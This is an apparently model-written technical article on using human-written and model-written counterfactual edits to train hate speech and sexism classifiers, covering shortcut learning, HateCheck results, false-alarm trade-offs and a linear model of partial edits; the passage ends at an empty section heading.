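# Human-written and model-written counterfactual data for training harm classifiers

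## Harm classifiers, shortcuts and counterfactual examples

A harm classifier is a model that labels text as harmful or harmless, where the harm may be toxicity, hate speech, sexism, or a request that a chatbot should refuse. These models learn from texts that people have labelled, and they often learn a wrong rule, such as that any mention of a minority is hateful. One remedy is to add counterfactual examples to the training data. A counterfactual example is a copy of a text, edited as little as possible to change one chosen feature. People wrote the first ones by hand. Language models can now write them too, or write the whole training set, but whether this makes the classifier better or worse depends heavily on how they do it.

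The best known of these classifiers is probably Perspective API, a free service that Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, opened in 2017. It returns a toxicity score for a short text. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), a review of 241 papers that use or study the service, reports that it handled 500 million requests a day at its peak and that the New York Times and Vox Media built it into their comment systems. The service ends on 31 December 2026. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* says that demand for a standalone tool has fallen.

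The large platforms run their own systems. By June 2026, AI did half of the content review at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*). *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that in November, Meta employees complained to the Guardian that these systems miss nuance and take down posts they should leave up. It also gives Meta's reply that in its latest tests, the systems made 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers and found 10% more violations. A large language model can read a platform's rules and judge a post directly, but running one on every post is often too slow and expensive. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which small, fast classifiers handle most of the traffic and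 large models handle the doubtful cases.

Chatbots also have harm classifiers, called safety filters, which screen what goes into a chatbot or comes out of it. Llama Guard, an open model from Meta, reads both the user's prompt and the chatbot's reply and marks each as safe or unsafe (*ExpGuard*, 2026). Anthropic uses such filters with its Claude Fable 5 model, and when one flags a biology question, a less capable model answers instead. The first version blocked almost all biology, including harmless questions about lab results. Anthropic then rewrote the filter's rules, made new training data from them and retrained the filter, which cut diversions to the less capable model by about 85%, according to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026).

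### How a classifier comes to rely on a shortcut

To train a harm classifier, a builder collects texts and has annotators label each one according to a guideline. Training then adjusts the model until its score, usually a number between 0 and 1, is high for texts labelled harmful and low for the rest. A threshold turns the score into a decision. The labels don't include the reason a text is harmful, so the model can reduce its error by using any property that correlates with the label, whether or not it has anything to do with harm.

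Suppose a developer collects 1,000 forum comments to train a harm classifier. Fifty contain the word "Muslims", and 45 of those 50 are hateful. A model that flags every comment containing the word is right about 45 of the 50, even though it ignores the rest of the text. It will also flag "The Muslims next door lent us their ladder." The word "Muslims" is a spurious feature, or shortcut, meaning that it correlates with the label in the training data but does not make a text harmful. Words that name a social group, known as identity terms, are the most common shortcuts in this field. Hartmann and colleagues recall that the sentence "I am a gay man" scored as toxic in Jigsaw's early tests.

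The builder may well not notice the shortcut. If the test data are another 1,000 comments from the same forum, nine in ten comments containing the word will again be hateful, and the model will score well. This is an in-domain test, because the test data come from the same source as the training data. An out-of-domain test uses data from a different source, such as the comment page of a local mosque. Perhaps one in fifty mentions of Muslims there is hateful, so the same model would be wrong about the other 49.

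Some of the labels will also be wrong, and such examples are called label noise. Annotators make mistakes, and many texts are ambiguous. Kath and colleagues give the example of "Sorry, I cannot do it for you", which can be neutral or abusive depending on the tone of voice. Guidelines also cause errors. Jigsaw's published definition required a toxic comment to be rude or unreasonable and also likely to drive people out of the discussion, but annotators could apply the label when a comment met only one of these conditions. A rude remark that would drive nobody away was therefore labeled toxic in the training data.

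### Label-flipping edits and identity swaps

A label-flipping edit makes a harmful text harmless, or the reverse. For example, an editor might change "Muslims should be thrown out of this town" to "Muslims should be made welcome in this town," keeping the group, the topic and most of the words. An identity swap changes only the group and should leave the label the same. "The Muslims next door lent us their ladder" is still harmless if "Muslims" is replaced with "Christians."

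In the earlier forum example, 45 of the fifty comments that mention Muslims are hateful and five are harmless. If an editor flips the label of every one but keeps the word "Muslims", the edits add 45 harmless comments and five hateful ones. The word then appears in fifty comments of each kind, so it no longer predicts whether a comment is hateful. A training set that combines originals with their label-flipping edits is called counterfactually augmented data (CAD). This balancing works only if the editor keeps the word. If the editor makes the hateful comments harmless by deleting "Muslims", the shortcut remains.

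Identity swaps go at the same problem by showing the model that the group makes no difference. Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, started from a toxicity model that gave "Some people are gay" a 98% chance of being toxic and "Some people are straight" 2%. They defined a fair classifier as one whose scores for a text and for its swapped copy never differ by more than a small fixed amount:

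|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ ε

Here f is the classifier's score, x the text, x′ the copy and ε the tolerance. For the pair above, the difference is 0.96. They tried three ways to shrink such differences. The first replaced every identity term with the same placeholder. The second added swapped copies to the training data with the same labels as the originals. The third added a training penalty that grew with the difference in scores. They reported that the placeholder and the penalty shrank the differences without lowering overall performance.

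Swapping one identity term for another can change a comment's correct label, as Garg and colleagues recognized. "That's so gay" is an insult on many forums but "That's so straight" is not, so copying the label "toxic" from the first to the second creates label noise. The researchers guessed that such pairs arise mainly from toxic comments, so in one variant they applied the penalty only to harmless comments. That is a rule of thumb, and someone still has to decide which pairs need different labels. Under the rating guidelines in *Flexible text generation for counterfactual fairness probing* (2022), human raters judge whether each altered text deserves the original's label.

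### The first training sets of edited pairs

The practice of training on label-flipping edits goes back to Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*. They studied film reviews and a task in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another. They hired crowd workers to revise 2,500 IMDb reviews to reverse their sentiment. Each revision had to fit the new label, stay coherent and make no unnecessary changes. One worker changed the description of a scene from one of the "worst ever" to one of the "wildest ever" and raised the rating from 3 stars to 8. In pilot runs a revision took about five minutes, and the researchers paid $0.65 for each. They read every revision and discarded roughly 2% because the sentiment had not changed or the text was spam.

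They then compared models trained on about 3,400 original reviews with models trained on the same number of texts, half originals and half edits. The table gives the percentage accuracy of two of their five model types: a support vector machine (SVM), which here classifies text by weighting individual words, and BERT, a Google language model pretrained on a large amount of text.

| Model and training data | Original reviews | Edited reviews | Amazon reviews | Twitter | Yelp reviews |
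|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM, originals only | 85.1 | 54.3 | 74.7 | 61.2 | 81.8 |
| SVM, originals and edits | 83.7 | 87.3 | 77.1 | 66.5 | 87.6 |
| BERT, originals only | 90.2 | 86.1 | 80.0 | 79.3 | 85.3 |
| BERT, originals and edits | 88.5 | 95.1 | 85.1 | 82.9 | 89.4 |

The SVM trained on the original reviews did little better than chance on the edited ones. Adding the edits to the training data lowered both models' scores by one to two points on the original kind of review and raised them by two to six points on data from elsewhere. Across all five model types and the three outside sources, the edits helped in 14 of 15 comparisons. The simple models' word weights show why. These models had treated "romantic" as a sign of praise and "horror" as a sign of criticism. Workers had no reason to change either word, so with the edits included, each appeared equally often under both labels and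 lost its weight.

The edits also left traces. BERT distinguished edited reviews from originals 77% of the time. This does little harm when people edit in both directions, but if a data set held only edits from hateful to harmless, a classifier could learn a new shortcut, that text which seems edited is harmless. The gains on outside data did not always recur either. Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, call the later results mixed. Sen, Samory and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactually Augmented Data and Unintended Bias*, tested human-made pairs for sexism and hate speech.

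### Training text from language models

Synthetic data is training text that a language model has written. The model can produce it in three ways. It can edit an original, as the crowd workers did, and the builder records the opposite label. It can paraphrase an original, for example as "This town ought to get rid of its Muslims", and the label stays the same. Or it can generate text without an original, from a prompt such as a request for fifty hateful comments in the style of a local newspaper's readers, and the builder takes the label from the prompt. Kath and colleagues describe a large collection of this last kind, 274,000 toxic and benign statements about demographic groups that researchers produced in 2022 with OpenAI's GPT-3.

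With any of these methods, the label comes from the instruction, and the text may not match it. An edit can fail to flip the label, a paraphrase can soften an insult until it is no longer hateful, and a model asked for hateful comments may write mild ones or refuse. The same survey offers some evidence of this problem. When researchers asked language models to explain toxic posts, the models frequently left out the toxic expressions, and models differed widely in which harmful texts they would write. The methods also differ in the variety of text they produce. Edits and paraphrases keep to the topics of their originals, whereas generated text can cover any topic, though in practice its range depends on what the model tends to write.

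Builders accept these risks partly because of cost. The first Llama Guard, in 2023, had 13,997 training examples. Qwen3Guard, a 2025 filter built on the Qwen-3 language model, had 1.19 million, and YuFeng-XGuard had 2.8 million in 2026, according to a table in *TRACE* (2026). At the film-review rate of $0.65 and five minutes apiece, 1.19 million human edits would cost about $770,000 and take nearly 100,000 hours. Shorter texts would not save much, since workers still needed four minutes to revise a single sentence.

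Hateful text is also scarce. Only 5% to 6% of the tweets in two widely used collections are hateful, so annotators must read about twenty to find one. New slang and coded insults also appear faster than people can label them. Reading this material is a strain too. In *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, who chair the board that reviews Meta's content decisions, say AI moderation could spare human reviewers the most odious material. People who write or label hate speech for training sets would presumably welcome the same relief.

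### Measuring a classifier

Take 1,000 posts, of which 100 are hateful. A classifier flags 80 of the hateful posts and 90 of the 900 harmless ones.

| Measure | What it is | Sum | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | share of hateful posts that it flags | 80 / 100 | 80% |
| Precision | share of flagged posts that are hateful | 80 / 170 | 47% |
| False positive rate | share of harmless posts that it flags | 90 / 900 | 10% |
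| F1 for hate | harmonic mean of precision and recall | 160 / 270 | 0.59 |
| F1 for harmless | the same, with "harmless" as the target | 1,620 / 1,730 | 0.94 |
| Macro-F1 | average of the two F1 scores | (0.59 + 0.94) / 2 | 0.76 |

Accuracy is 89% here, but a classifier that flags nothing would score 90%. Researchers therefore prefer macro-F1, which weights both classes equally and would give that classifier 0.47. But macro-F1 can rise when a classifier catches more hate, even if it also raises more false alarms, so studies of identity terms usually report the false positive rate as well.

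Precision depends on how rare hatred is. If the classifier in the example keeps the same recall and false positive rate but only 10 posts in 1,000 are hateful, it flags 8 of them along with 99 harmless posts, and its precision drops to about 7%. This matters when reading published figures. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) states, under the name "enforcement precision", that Meta wrongly removed less than 0.1% of the hundreds of billions of pieces of content posted in a quarter. For scale, 0.1% of 100 billion posts is 100 million. The denominator is everything that people posted, so the figure resembles a false positive rate and doesn't show what share of the removals were mistakes.

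### HateCheck

All these measures depend on the test data, and a model can score well on an in-domain test by using shortcuts that also work in the training data. *HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) is a test suite designed to avoid this problem. It has 3,728 short English cases in 29 categories, each testing one ability. Eighteen categories cover distinct kinds of hate, such as threats, slurs and odd spellings. The other eleven cover harmless texts that look like hate: reclaimed slurs, denials ("No Muslim deserves to die"), and people quoting hate speech to condemn it. The researchers chose the categories using earlier research and interviews with 21 staff of organisations that deal with online hate. Most cases come from templates with a slot for one of seven groups of people, so each group gets equal treatment. Five annotators checked every case, and the researchers dropped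 any case on which fewer than four agreed with the intended label, along with all others from the same template.

HateCheck tested two BERT classifiers, each trained on one of the two collections of tweets in which hate is scarce. Both had scored a macro-F1 of about 0.70 on held-out tweets from their own collections, but those scores did not reveal the failures that HateCheck found. The classifiers flagged 64% and 52% of its harmless cases, and each recognised only about one denial in eight as harmless. One of them flagged nearly four out of five sentences like "I love [group]" and missed far more hate against women than against any other group. Perspective did best overall, with 77% of all cases correct, yet it recognised fewer than 4% of the denials as harmless.

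HateCheck has limits, some of which its makers point out. A good result on one group of test cases means only that a particular weakness did not show up. The cases average nine words and are far tidier than real posts, and 69% of them are hateful, so precision and F1 on HateCheck do not carry over to a live comment page. It covers only English, though *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extends the design to ten languages. Röttger and colleagues also wrote every harmless case as a minimal change to a hateful one, such as "I love immigrants" from "I hate immigrants", which is effectively a label-flipping edit. The test cases therefore resemble the training data of a classifier trained on CAD, and a high score for that classifier is weaker evidence than the same score on unedited posts.

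## Human edits for sexism and hate speech, and the false alarms they cause

Much of what researchers know about label-flipping edits for harm classifiers comes from two English data sets. For one, crowd workers rewrote sexist texts to remove the sexism. For the other, trained annotators wrote texts to fool a classifier, then edited them to flip the label. Classifiers trained on either set catch more sexism or hate in data from other sources. They also tend to raise more false alarms on harmless posts that mention women or minorities, probably because many of the edits removed the words for those groups.

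### Making sexist texts harmless

Earlier collections of sexist tweets each used their own definition of sexism. Samory, Sen and colleagues (2020), in *Call me sexist, but*, built a common definition from seven questionnaires that psychologists use to measure sexist attitudes. It covers four kinds of opinion: rules for how women or men should behave, stereotypes about them, defences of inequality, and denials that inequality exists. Wording alone can also make a text sexist, as with a gendered insult.

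The texts came from older tweet collections, new tweets containing the words "call me sexist, but", and questionnaire statements such as "Men are better leaders than women." The researchers removed the phrase from the new tweets before the main labelling because, in a pilot, it led annotators to assume that whatever followed was sexist. Five crowd workers then judged each sampled text, and the majority vote determined its label. These judgments showed a lot of label noise in the older data. The workers found only 278 sexist tweets in a sample of 678 that earlier researchers had labelled as hostile sexism. They found 183 in a collection of 678 "benevolent" tweets, which supposedly praised women while treating them as weak. Some of the other tweets were rude but not sexist, including abuse of a television personality named Kat.

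The researchers showed workers sexist texts, each with the category that annotators had chosen for it, and asked them to remove the sexism while changing as little as possible and keeping the text coherent. Given "women are usually not as smart as men", for instance, a worker could delete the "not" or change "smart" to "tall". Workers earned 20 cents per edit and qualified by labelling at least four of five test sentences correctly. They wrote about 2,250 edits of 1,303 texts. Annotators labelled the edits as they had labelled the originals, and the researchers discarded the 2.3% that were still sexist. Workers did not edit any harmless texts to make them sexist.

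Classifiers trained without the edits performed poorly on them. A logistic regression, a simple model that adds up a weight for each word, had a macro-F1 of about 0.90 on the older tweets, but less than 0.70 once edited texts replaced the harmless tweets in the test. The older tweets were an easy test, since a rule that labelled every text with a gender word as sexist reached 0.73 on them with their old labels and no training. Adding edits to the training data made the classifiers more robust, and BERT trained on all the sources plus edits had the best average result. However, it reached only 0.63 on the questionnaire statements, compared with 0.60 without the edits.

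### Writing texts to fool a classifier

In *Learning from the Worst*, Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues (2020) collected their data in four rounds. They started with a classifier built on RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, and trained on 468,928 texts from eleven public data sets. Annotators wrote texts in a web page that immediately showed whether the classifier had made a mistake. After each round, the researchers retrained the classifier with the new texts, and the annotators tried to fool the new version. Twenty people, paid £16 an hour, produced 41,255 texts over about four months. Of these texts, 54% are hateful and about 15,000 are edits of other texts.

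In the first round, annotators relied on their own ideas. In the second, they received 22 suggestions based on known weaknesses of such classifiers. For hateful texts, these included misspelling key words and phrasing the attack in loving language. For harmless texts, they included swearing and insults aimed at a single person. In the third and fourth rounds, annotators drew on real hateful posts, which they had to change substantially. In the fourth, each annotator focused on one group and also looked for harmless texts that might confuse the classifier, such as neutral discussions of that group.

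From the second round on, half of the texts were edits that flipped the label. Annotators were asked to make realistic edits that clearly deserved the new label, varied in target and method, and changed as little as those aims allowed. They often replaced the target, for example "black people" with "the local council". They also reversed the sentiment ("It's wonderful having gay people round here"), negated the attack, or quoted it in order to comment on it. They made these edits without seeing the classifier's prediction.

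In the later rounds, three to five other annotators judged each new text that had fooled the classifier, and one judged each edit. Experts settled the disputed cases, between 760 and 981 per round. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, agreement on the unedited texts fell from 0.82 in the second round to 0.55 in the third and 0.52 in the fourth, as the share of subtle hostility grew. Eighteen edits ended up with the same label as their originals. *People Make Better Edits* (Sen, Assenmacher and colleagues, 2023) later used language models to edit the originals from both data sets, without this kind of checking.

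The next table gives the share of each round's texts that the classifier of that round got wrong.

| Round | All texts | Hateful texts missed | Harmless texts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.7% | 49.2% | 64.6% |
| 2 | 34.3% | 29.7% | 38.9% |
| 3 | 27.8% | 35.1% | 20.5% |
| 4 | 27.7% | 31.7% | 23.7% |

The classifiers improved more on harmless texts, and that improvement may be larger than measured because the annotators became more skilful and wrote harder texts each round. Across the rounds, the classifiers missed 18% of threats but 46% of veiled hostility and 55% of texts praising hateful people or events.

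After the second round, Vidgen and colleagues found that some annotators had used templates, writing the same insult about one group after another. They banned the practice because such texts were easy to classify. They also found that the classifier had adapted to individual annotators, doing well on new texts by people whose work it had trained on and much worse on texts by others. They therefore took about half of every test set from annotators absent from the training data.

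On HateCheck, overall accuracy rose from 60% for the first classifier to 95% for the last. The second classifier, trained on the first round's texts but on no edits, correctly classified only 67% of the harmless cases, fewer than the first, while the last correctly classified 93%. The edits may explain some of the improvement, but the data also grew in other ways. HateCheck was also not a fully independent test. Vidgen and some colleagues worked on both projects, the second round's suggestions target many of the weaknesses that HateCheck tests, and 21 of the annotators' texts match HateCheck cases apart from capitals and punctuation.

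### Construct-driven and general edits

Both sets of editors could choose how to flip a label, and they chose differently. Sen, Samory and colleagues (2021), in *How Does Counterfactually Augmented Data Impact Models for Social Computing Constructs?*, sorted the edits into two types. In social science, a construct is the thing to be measured, here sexism or hate speech. A construct-driven edit changes the words that tie the text to the construct, which are gender words for sexism and identity terms or slurs for hate speech. For example, "Females should not commentate on sport" became "AI should not commentate on sport", and an insult to immigrants became one to "my brother". Such an edit is supposed to change the label, unlike an identity swap, because neither AI nor somebody's brother is a group the definition protects.

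All other edits are general. They make a change that could flip the label in many tasks, such as adding a negation, a hedge or sarcasm. "Women are usually as smart as men" is a general edit because it keeps the gender words and changes the claim.

The researchers sorted thousands of pairs with a program that checked the words each edit added or removed against word lists. They reviewed 100 pairs by hand and found 89 correctly sorted. Misspelled slurs caused some of the errors. By this method, 79% of the sexism edits changed a gender word. Of the hate speech edits, 23% changed an identity term, 55% changed an emotional word such as "hate" or "wonderful", and 16% involved a negation. One edit can count in several categories. The list of identity terms for hate speech consisted of slurs and hateful terms, so the 23% may leave out edits that replaced a neutral name for a group.

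Sen and colleagues then trained classifiers with and without edits, keeping the training sets the same size by removing an original for each edit they added. Training with edits raised BERT's macro-F1 on out-of-domain data from 0.56 to 0.66 for sexism and from 0.63 to 0.66 for hate speech. On in-domain data, it fell from 0.84 to 0.81 for sexism and from 0.98 to 0.93 for hate speech. In tests with logistic regression, out-of-domain scores rose with the share of edits up to a point and then dropped, perhaps because the classifier had begun to learn the quirks of edited text. Construct-driven edits gave the best out-of-domain results for sexism, while an equal mix of the two edit types worked best for hate speech.

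### More hate caught, more false alarms

The 2021 paper reported F1 scores but no false positive rates, so it left open whether the edits caused more false alarms. In their 2022 paper, Sen and colleagues looked for false alarms in harmless posts that mention women or minorities, where they most expected to find them. They used the same data and model types as the 2021 paper, BERT and logistic regression. For hate speech, half of the training texts were edits. For sexism, where all edits are harmless, the training texts were 50% sexist originals, 25% harmless originals and 25% edits.

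The test posts came from two public collections of tweets that were not used in training. The researchers used word lists to keep only tweets with a gender word for the sexism test and only tweets with an identity term for the hate speech test. That left 1,178 sexist and 1,046 harmless tweets in the sexism test, and 625 hateful and 865 harmless tweets in the hate speech test.

| Task and model | Training data | Macro-F1 | Harmful tweets missed | Harmless tweets flagged |
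|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech, BERT | originals only | 0.60 | 44% | 36% |
| Hate speech, BERT | originals and edits | 0.65 | 24% | 43% |
| Sexism, BERT | originals only | 0.57 | 64% | 16% |
| Sexism, BERT | originals and edits | 0.65 | 33% | 37% |
| Hate speech, logistic regression | originals only | 0.40 | 93% | 12% |
| Hate speech, logistic regression | originals and edits | 0.58 | 53% | 31% |
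| Sexism, logistic regression | originals only | 0.51 | 71% | 19% |
| Sexism, logistic regression | originals and edits | 0.56 | 56% | 29% |

The edits raised macro-F1, reduced misses and increased false alarms in all four comparisons. In the hate speech test, BERT caught about 125 more hateful tweets and wrongly flagged about 60 more harmless ones. The balance would be less favorable on most platforms, where hateful posts are far rarer than the 42% in this test. If 5% of the posts mentioning a group were hateful, then in every 1,000 of those posts the classifier trained with edits would catch ten more hateful ones and wrongly flag 66 more harmless ones. For sexism, it would catch about 15 more and wrongly flag about 200 more. Some of those 200 would be posts by women describing sexism they had experienced, the kind of post that most worried Sen and colleagues.

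Part of the increase in false alarms may come from classifiers flagging more posts of every kind. The logistic regression trained on original hate speech data had few false alarms because it flagged so few posts, even hateful ones. Lowering a classifier's threshold also reduces misses and adds false alarms, without any edits. Sen and colleagues did not compare classifiers at equal recall or give false positive rates for posts without identity terms. Their figures show that false alarms rose, but not how much of the rise came from the identity terms themselves.

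False positives also rose on held-out texts from the training sources. Among harmless texts with a gender word, BERT's false positive rate rose from 21% to 41%. For hate speech it rose from zero to 10%, but this test had only about 40 harmless texts, so the increase represents four texts.

### The exception on HateCheck

On HateCheck, training the hate speech version of BERT with human edits cut its false positive rate from 24% to 8% and its miss rate from 35% to 13%, and raised its macro-F1 from 0.67 to 0.88. The sexism version, tested on the cases about women, showed the usual rise in false positives, from 32% to 49%. Logistic regression had more false alarms in both tasks.

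To explain the exception, Sen and colleagues read the cases that only the classifier trained with edits got right. These included kind remarks about minorities, such as "I absolutely adore Muslims". More than half of the hate speech edits had changed an emotional word, so many training pairs mentioned the same group but expressed different feelings towards it, which forces a classifier to learn that the feeling matters.

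The word weights in the 2021 paper suggest a further reason. In the logistic regression trained only on the original hate speech texts, the strongest indicator of "hateful" was the word "love", with a weight of 11.32, and the strongest indicator of "harmless" was a swear word. Annotators had hidden hatred in loving language and put swear words into harmless texts because both tricks fooled the classifier. A model trained on those texts alone could learn to treat "love" as a sign of hate, and would then misclassify HateCheck's "I love [group]". When the edits were included in training, neither word was among the twenty strongest indicators for either label. If BERT had learned the same rules from the originals, part of its improvement on HateCheck came from correcting a flaw specific to this data set.

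HateCheck's cases also resemble the edits, and both include negated and quoted attacks. The tweets in the other test are closer to what a platform has to judge, so the rise from 36% to 43% on those tweets is probably a better guide to live use than the fall from 24% to 8% on HateCheck.

### How editing identity words strengthens the link

Hate speech targets a group by definition, so a classifier should give some weight to identity terms. In 2021, Sen and colleagues therefore counted gender words as "core" features of sexism and took their growing weight as a sign that the edits worked. They warned, however, that this could lead a classifier to flag people who disclose their identity or report abuse. A classifier that treats an identity term as sufficient evidence of hate speech will flag anyone who mentions the group.

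Construct-driven edits push a classifier toward treating gender words as a sign of sexism. In a hypothetical training set of 100 sexist and 100 harmless texts, 90 of the sexist texts and 50 of the harmless ones contain a gender word. A text with a gender word is therefore sexist in 90 of 140 cases, or 64%. If edits replace half of the harmless texts, as in the sexism experiments, the 50 remaining harmless originals include 25 with a gender word. If four in five edits remove the gender word, about 10 of the 50 edits still have one. A text with a gender word is now sexist in 90 of 125 cases, or 72%, so gender words predict sexism better than before.

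Training on the pairs adds to this effect. For example, "Females should not commentate on sport" and "AI should not commentate on sport" differ only in their first word, so a classifier must rely on that word to label one sexist and the other harmless. Joshi and He showed with a linear model that training on such pairs can also keep a classifier from learning useful features that the edits left unchanged.

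The sexism classifier's weights changed accordingly. In the table, a positive weight moves the score towards "sexist" and a negative one moves it towards "harmless".

| Word | Originals only | Originals and edits |
|---|---|---|
| women | 3.67 | 6.08 |
| woman | 2.39 | 4.31 |
| girl | 2.14 | 3.92 |
| football | 2.98 | 1.25 |
| people | −1.97 | −3.37 |

The edits reduced the weight of "football" by more than half, as intended, since the word was a shortcut probably left over from tweets about female commentators. But the weight of "women" rose by about two thirds. "Adults", "kids", "grownups" and "elders" entered the top twenty words for the harmless class, presumably because workers had used them to replace "women". The hate speech classifier learned similar substitutes, including "food", "cars", "cats" and "foxes". These weights come from logistic regression, which treats each word separately.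 BERT reads words in context and could in principle learn a subtler rule, but its false alarms rose too.

A general edit has the opposite effect on the count. "Women are usually as smart as men" is harmless but contains two gender words, and every such text weakens the link between gender words and sexism. Training data with both types of edit gives a classifier examples of texts that stop being sexist when either the target or the attack is removed, so neither alone is enough to make a text sexist.

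Sen and colleagues tested this by training separate classifiers on construct-driven edits, general edits and an equal mix of the two, with edits making up 20% of each training set. On HateCheck, BERT raised the most false alarms for both sexism and hate speech when trained with construct-driven edits. For hate speech, the mix reduced false alarms without lowering macro-F1. The table below gives the false positive rates on held-out texts from the training sources that contain a gender word or identity term.

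| Task and model | Construct-driven edits | Equal mix | General edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech, BERT | 8% | 2% | 0% |
| Hate speech, logistic regression | 15% | 12% | 2% |
| Sexism, BERT | 29% | 25% | 27% |
| Sexism, logistic regression | 35% | 25% | 23% |

The mix caused fewer false alarms than construct-driven edits in every row, but the difference was small for BERT. In the first row, which has roughly 40 harmless texts, 8% is about three texts and 2% is about one. In the sexism row, which has 385 harmless texts, the mix lowered BERT's false alarm rate by four percentage points, but the rate was still above the 21% BERT had with no edits. General edits alone caused few false alarms, but in the 2021 experiments they gave uneven results on data from elsewhere. A builder who wants both few false alarms and reliable results on outside data therefore has to ask editors for variety,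 because crowd workers who chose their own edits changed the gender word in four cases out of five.

### Identity terms in current classifiers

False alarms over identity terms are still common in the small classifiers that platforms run at scale. *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026) reports that all but one of the detectors tested did badly on texts about gay people, many of them harmless. Perspective correctly flagged 87 hateful texts and wrongly flagged 508 harmless ones, a precision of about 15%. One of the harmless texts began "Gay people are awesome, and I wouldn't want to be straight".

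Large language models that classify from a prompt do much better, at least on HateCheck. Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, tested four of them. All exceeded 95% balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of hateful and harmless cases that a model gets right. Wang and Song also compared groups using the 421 HateCheck templates that exist for all seven, so that only the identity term varied. The gaps in false alarms between groups largely vanished, because they had come mostly from reclaimed slurs, which HateCheck includes for only some groups. However, HateCheck has been public since 2020, so its cases may have been in the models' training data.

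The remaining gap was in the opposite direction, with two of the models missing hateful statements about women more often than the same statements about other groups, by 8.3 and 4.4 percentage points. When prompted for reasons, the models often described an attack on women as personal dislike or as aimed at one individual, but treated the same sentence about another group as an attack on that group. Adding HateCheck's definition of hate speech, which names sex as a protected characteristic, to the prompt did not close the gap.

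## Why edits that miss part of the harm can hurt

Edits that replace the identity word make a classifier give that word more weight, which causes false alarms. The words left unchanged also affect what the classifier learns. If every hateful text in the training set has a harmless version that repeats most of its hostile language, the classifier learns that this language doesn't affect the label, and it may miss other texts that are hateful in the same way. Joshi and He built a small mathematical model of this problem and tested the idea on edits that crowd workers had written for other tasks.

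### A linear model of edits

The model treats a text as a list of numbers, one for each feature. Robust features determine the label and go with it wherever the text comes from. Spurious features go with it only in the training data. The label y is +1 or −1, with equal probability. Robust features have the average value yμᵣ and spurious ones yμₛ, where μᵣ and μₛ are lists of means, and independent random noise spreads each feature around its average. The classifier's score is a weighted sum of the features, with weights chosen to bring the score as close as possible to y (least squares). If the noise has variance 1, those weights are

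w = μ / (1 + |μ|²)

Here μ lists the means of the features that still correlate with the label in the training data, and |μ|² is the sum of the squares of those means. A feature with the same average under both labels gets a weight of zero.

The model applies to any task with two labels, such as hate speech detection. Suppose there are two robust features, an insult with mean 0.6 and a threat with mean 0.8, and one spurious feature, a topic word with mean 1. The squares of the robust means add up to 0.36 + 0.64 = 1, so μᵣ has length one, as does μₛ. In unedited data |μ|² is 2, so the formula divides every mean by 3, and the topic word gets the largest weight.

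An edit adds a vector to the text. The ideal edit moves the insult and the threat from their averages under one label to their averages under the other, and does not change the topic word. In a training set of originals and edits, the topic word then has the same average under both labels, and its weight falls to zero. The insult and the threat get weights of 0.3 and 0.4, which are the best weights for a classifier that ignores the topic word.

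If editors change only the insults, the threat stays the same when the label changes, just as the topic word does. Least squares therefore treats the threat and the topic word alike and gives both a weight of zero.

| Training data | Insult weight | Threat weight | Topic weight | Error on new data | Accuracy on new data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originals only | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.167 | 76.0% |
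| Both robust features edited | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 | 84.1% |
| Only insults edited | 0.44 | 0 | 0 | 0.235 | 72.6% |
| Only threats edited | 0 | 0.49 | 0 | 0.110 | 78.8% |

In the new data, the topic word is unrelated to the label. The error is the average squared gap between a classifier's score and the score it would give with the ideal weights. Editing only the insults produces a larger error than making no edits, while editing only the threats reduces the error.

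### How much an editor has to change

Let a be the squared length of the edited part of μᵣ, which is 0.36 for the insults and 0.64 for the threats. Without edits, the weights miss the ideal ones by μᵣ/6 on the robust features and μₛ/3 on the spurious ones. The first gap adds 2/36 to the error and the second adds 1/9, for a total of 1/6. With partial edits, the error is

1/2 + a/(1 + a) − 2a/(1 + a) = (1 − a) / (2(1 + a))

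The first term is the average square of the ideal score, the second is the average square of the score after partial edits, and the third is twice the average product of the two scores. Partial edits hurt when the result exceeds 1/6. This happens when 3(1 − a) > 1 + a, which simplifies to a < 1/2.

Under Joshi and He's own assumptions, the correct threshold is 1/2, not the roughly 0.767 they print. The error is in their Appendix A, where they set the correlation between the edited and the unedited robust features to zero. This makes the third term a, when it should be 2a/(1 + a). Those features do correlate in the new data, since both follow the label, and the first term already counts that correlation. For the edits to threats, a is 0.64, which falls between the two thresholds. The printed threshold implies that these edits hurt, but they cut the error from 0.167 to 0.110. The paper's main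 claim, that edits covering too little of the harm do worse than no edits, still holds after the correction.

A separate analysis gives the same answer. In *Unlock the Potential of Counterfactually-Augmented Data in Out-Of-Distribution Generalization*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2023) used a different linear classifier, Fisher's linear discriminant. They measured the angle between its weights and the ideal weights. With means of length one, the cosine of that angle is 1/√2 without edits and √a with partial edits, so the two are equal at a = 1/2.

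The threshold depends on the strength of the shortcut. If the squared length of μₛ is s² instead of 1, the threshold is 1/(1 + s²) by the same algebra. With a strong shortcut (s² = 3), edits help once a exceeds 1/4, but with a weak one (s² = 1/4), they must cover more than 0.8 of the robust signal because removing the shortcut gains little. The calculation also assumes unlimited training data and a shortcut that is useless in the new data. I don't expect a builder to apply the threshold directly, because a is unknown for real texts and the share of words an editor changed doesn't measure it.

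### Experiments on inference and question answering

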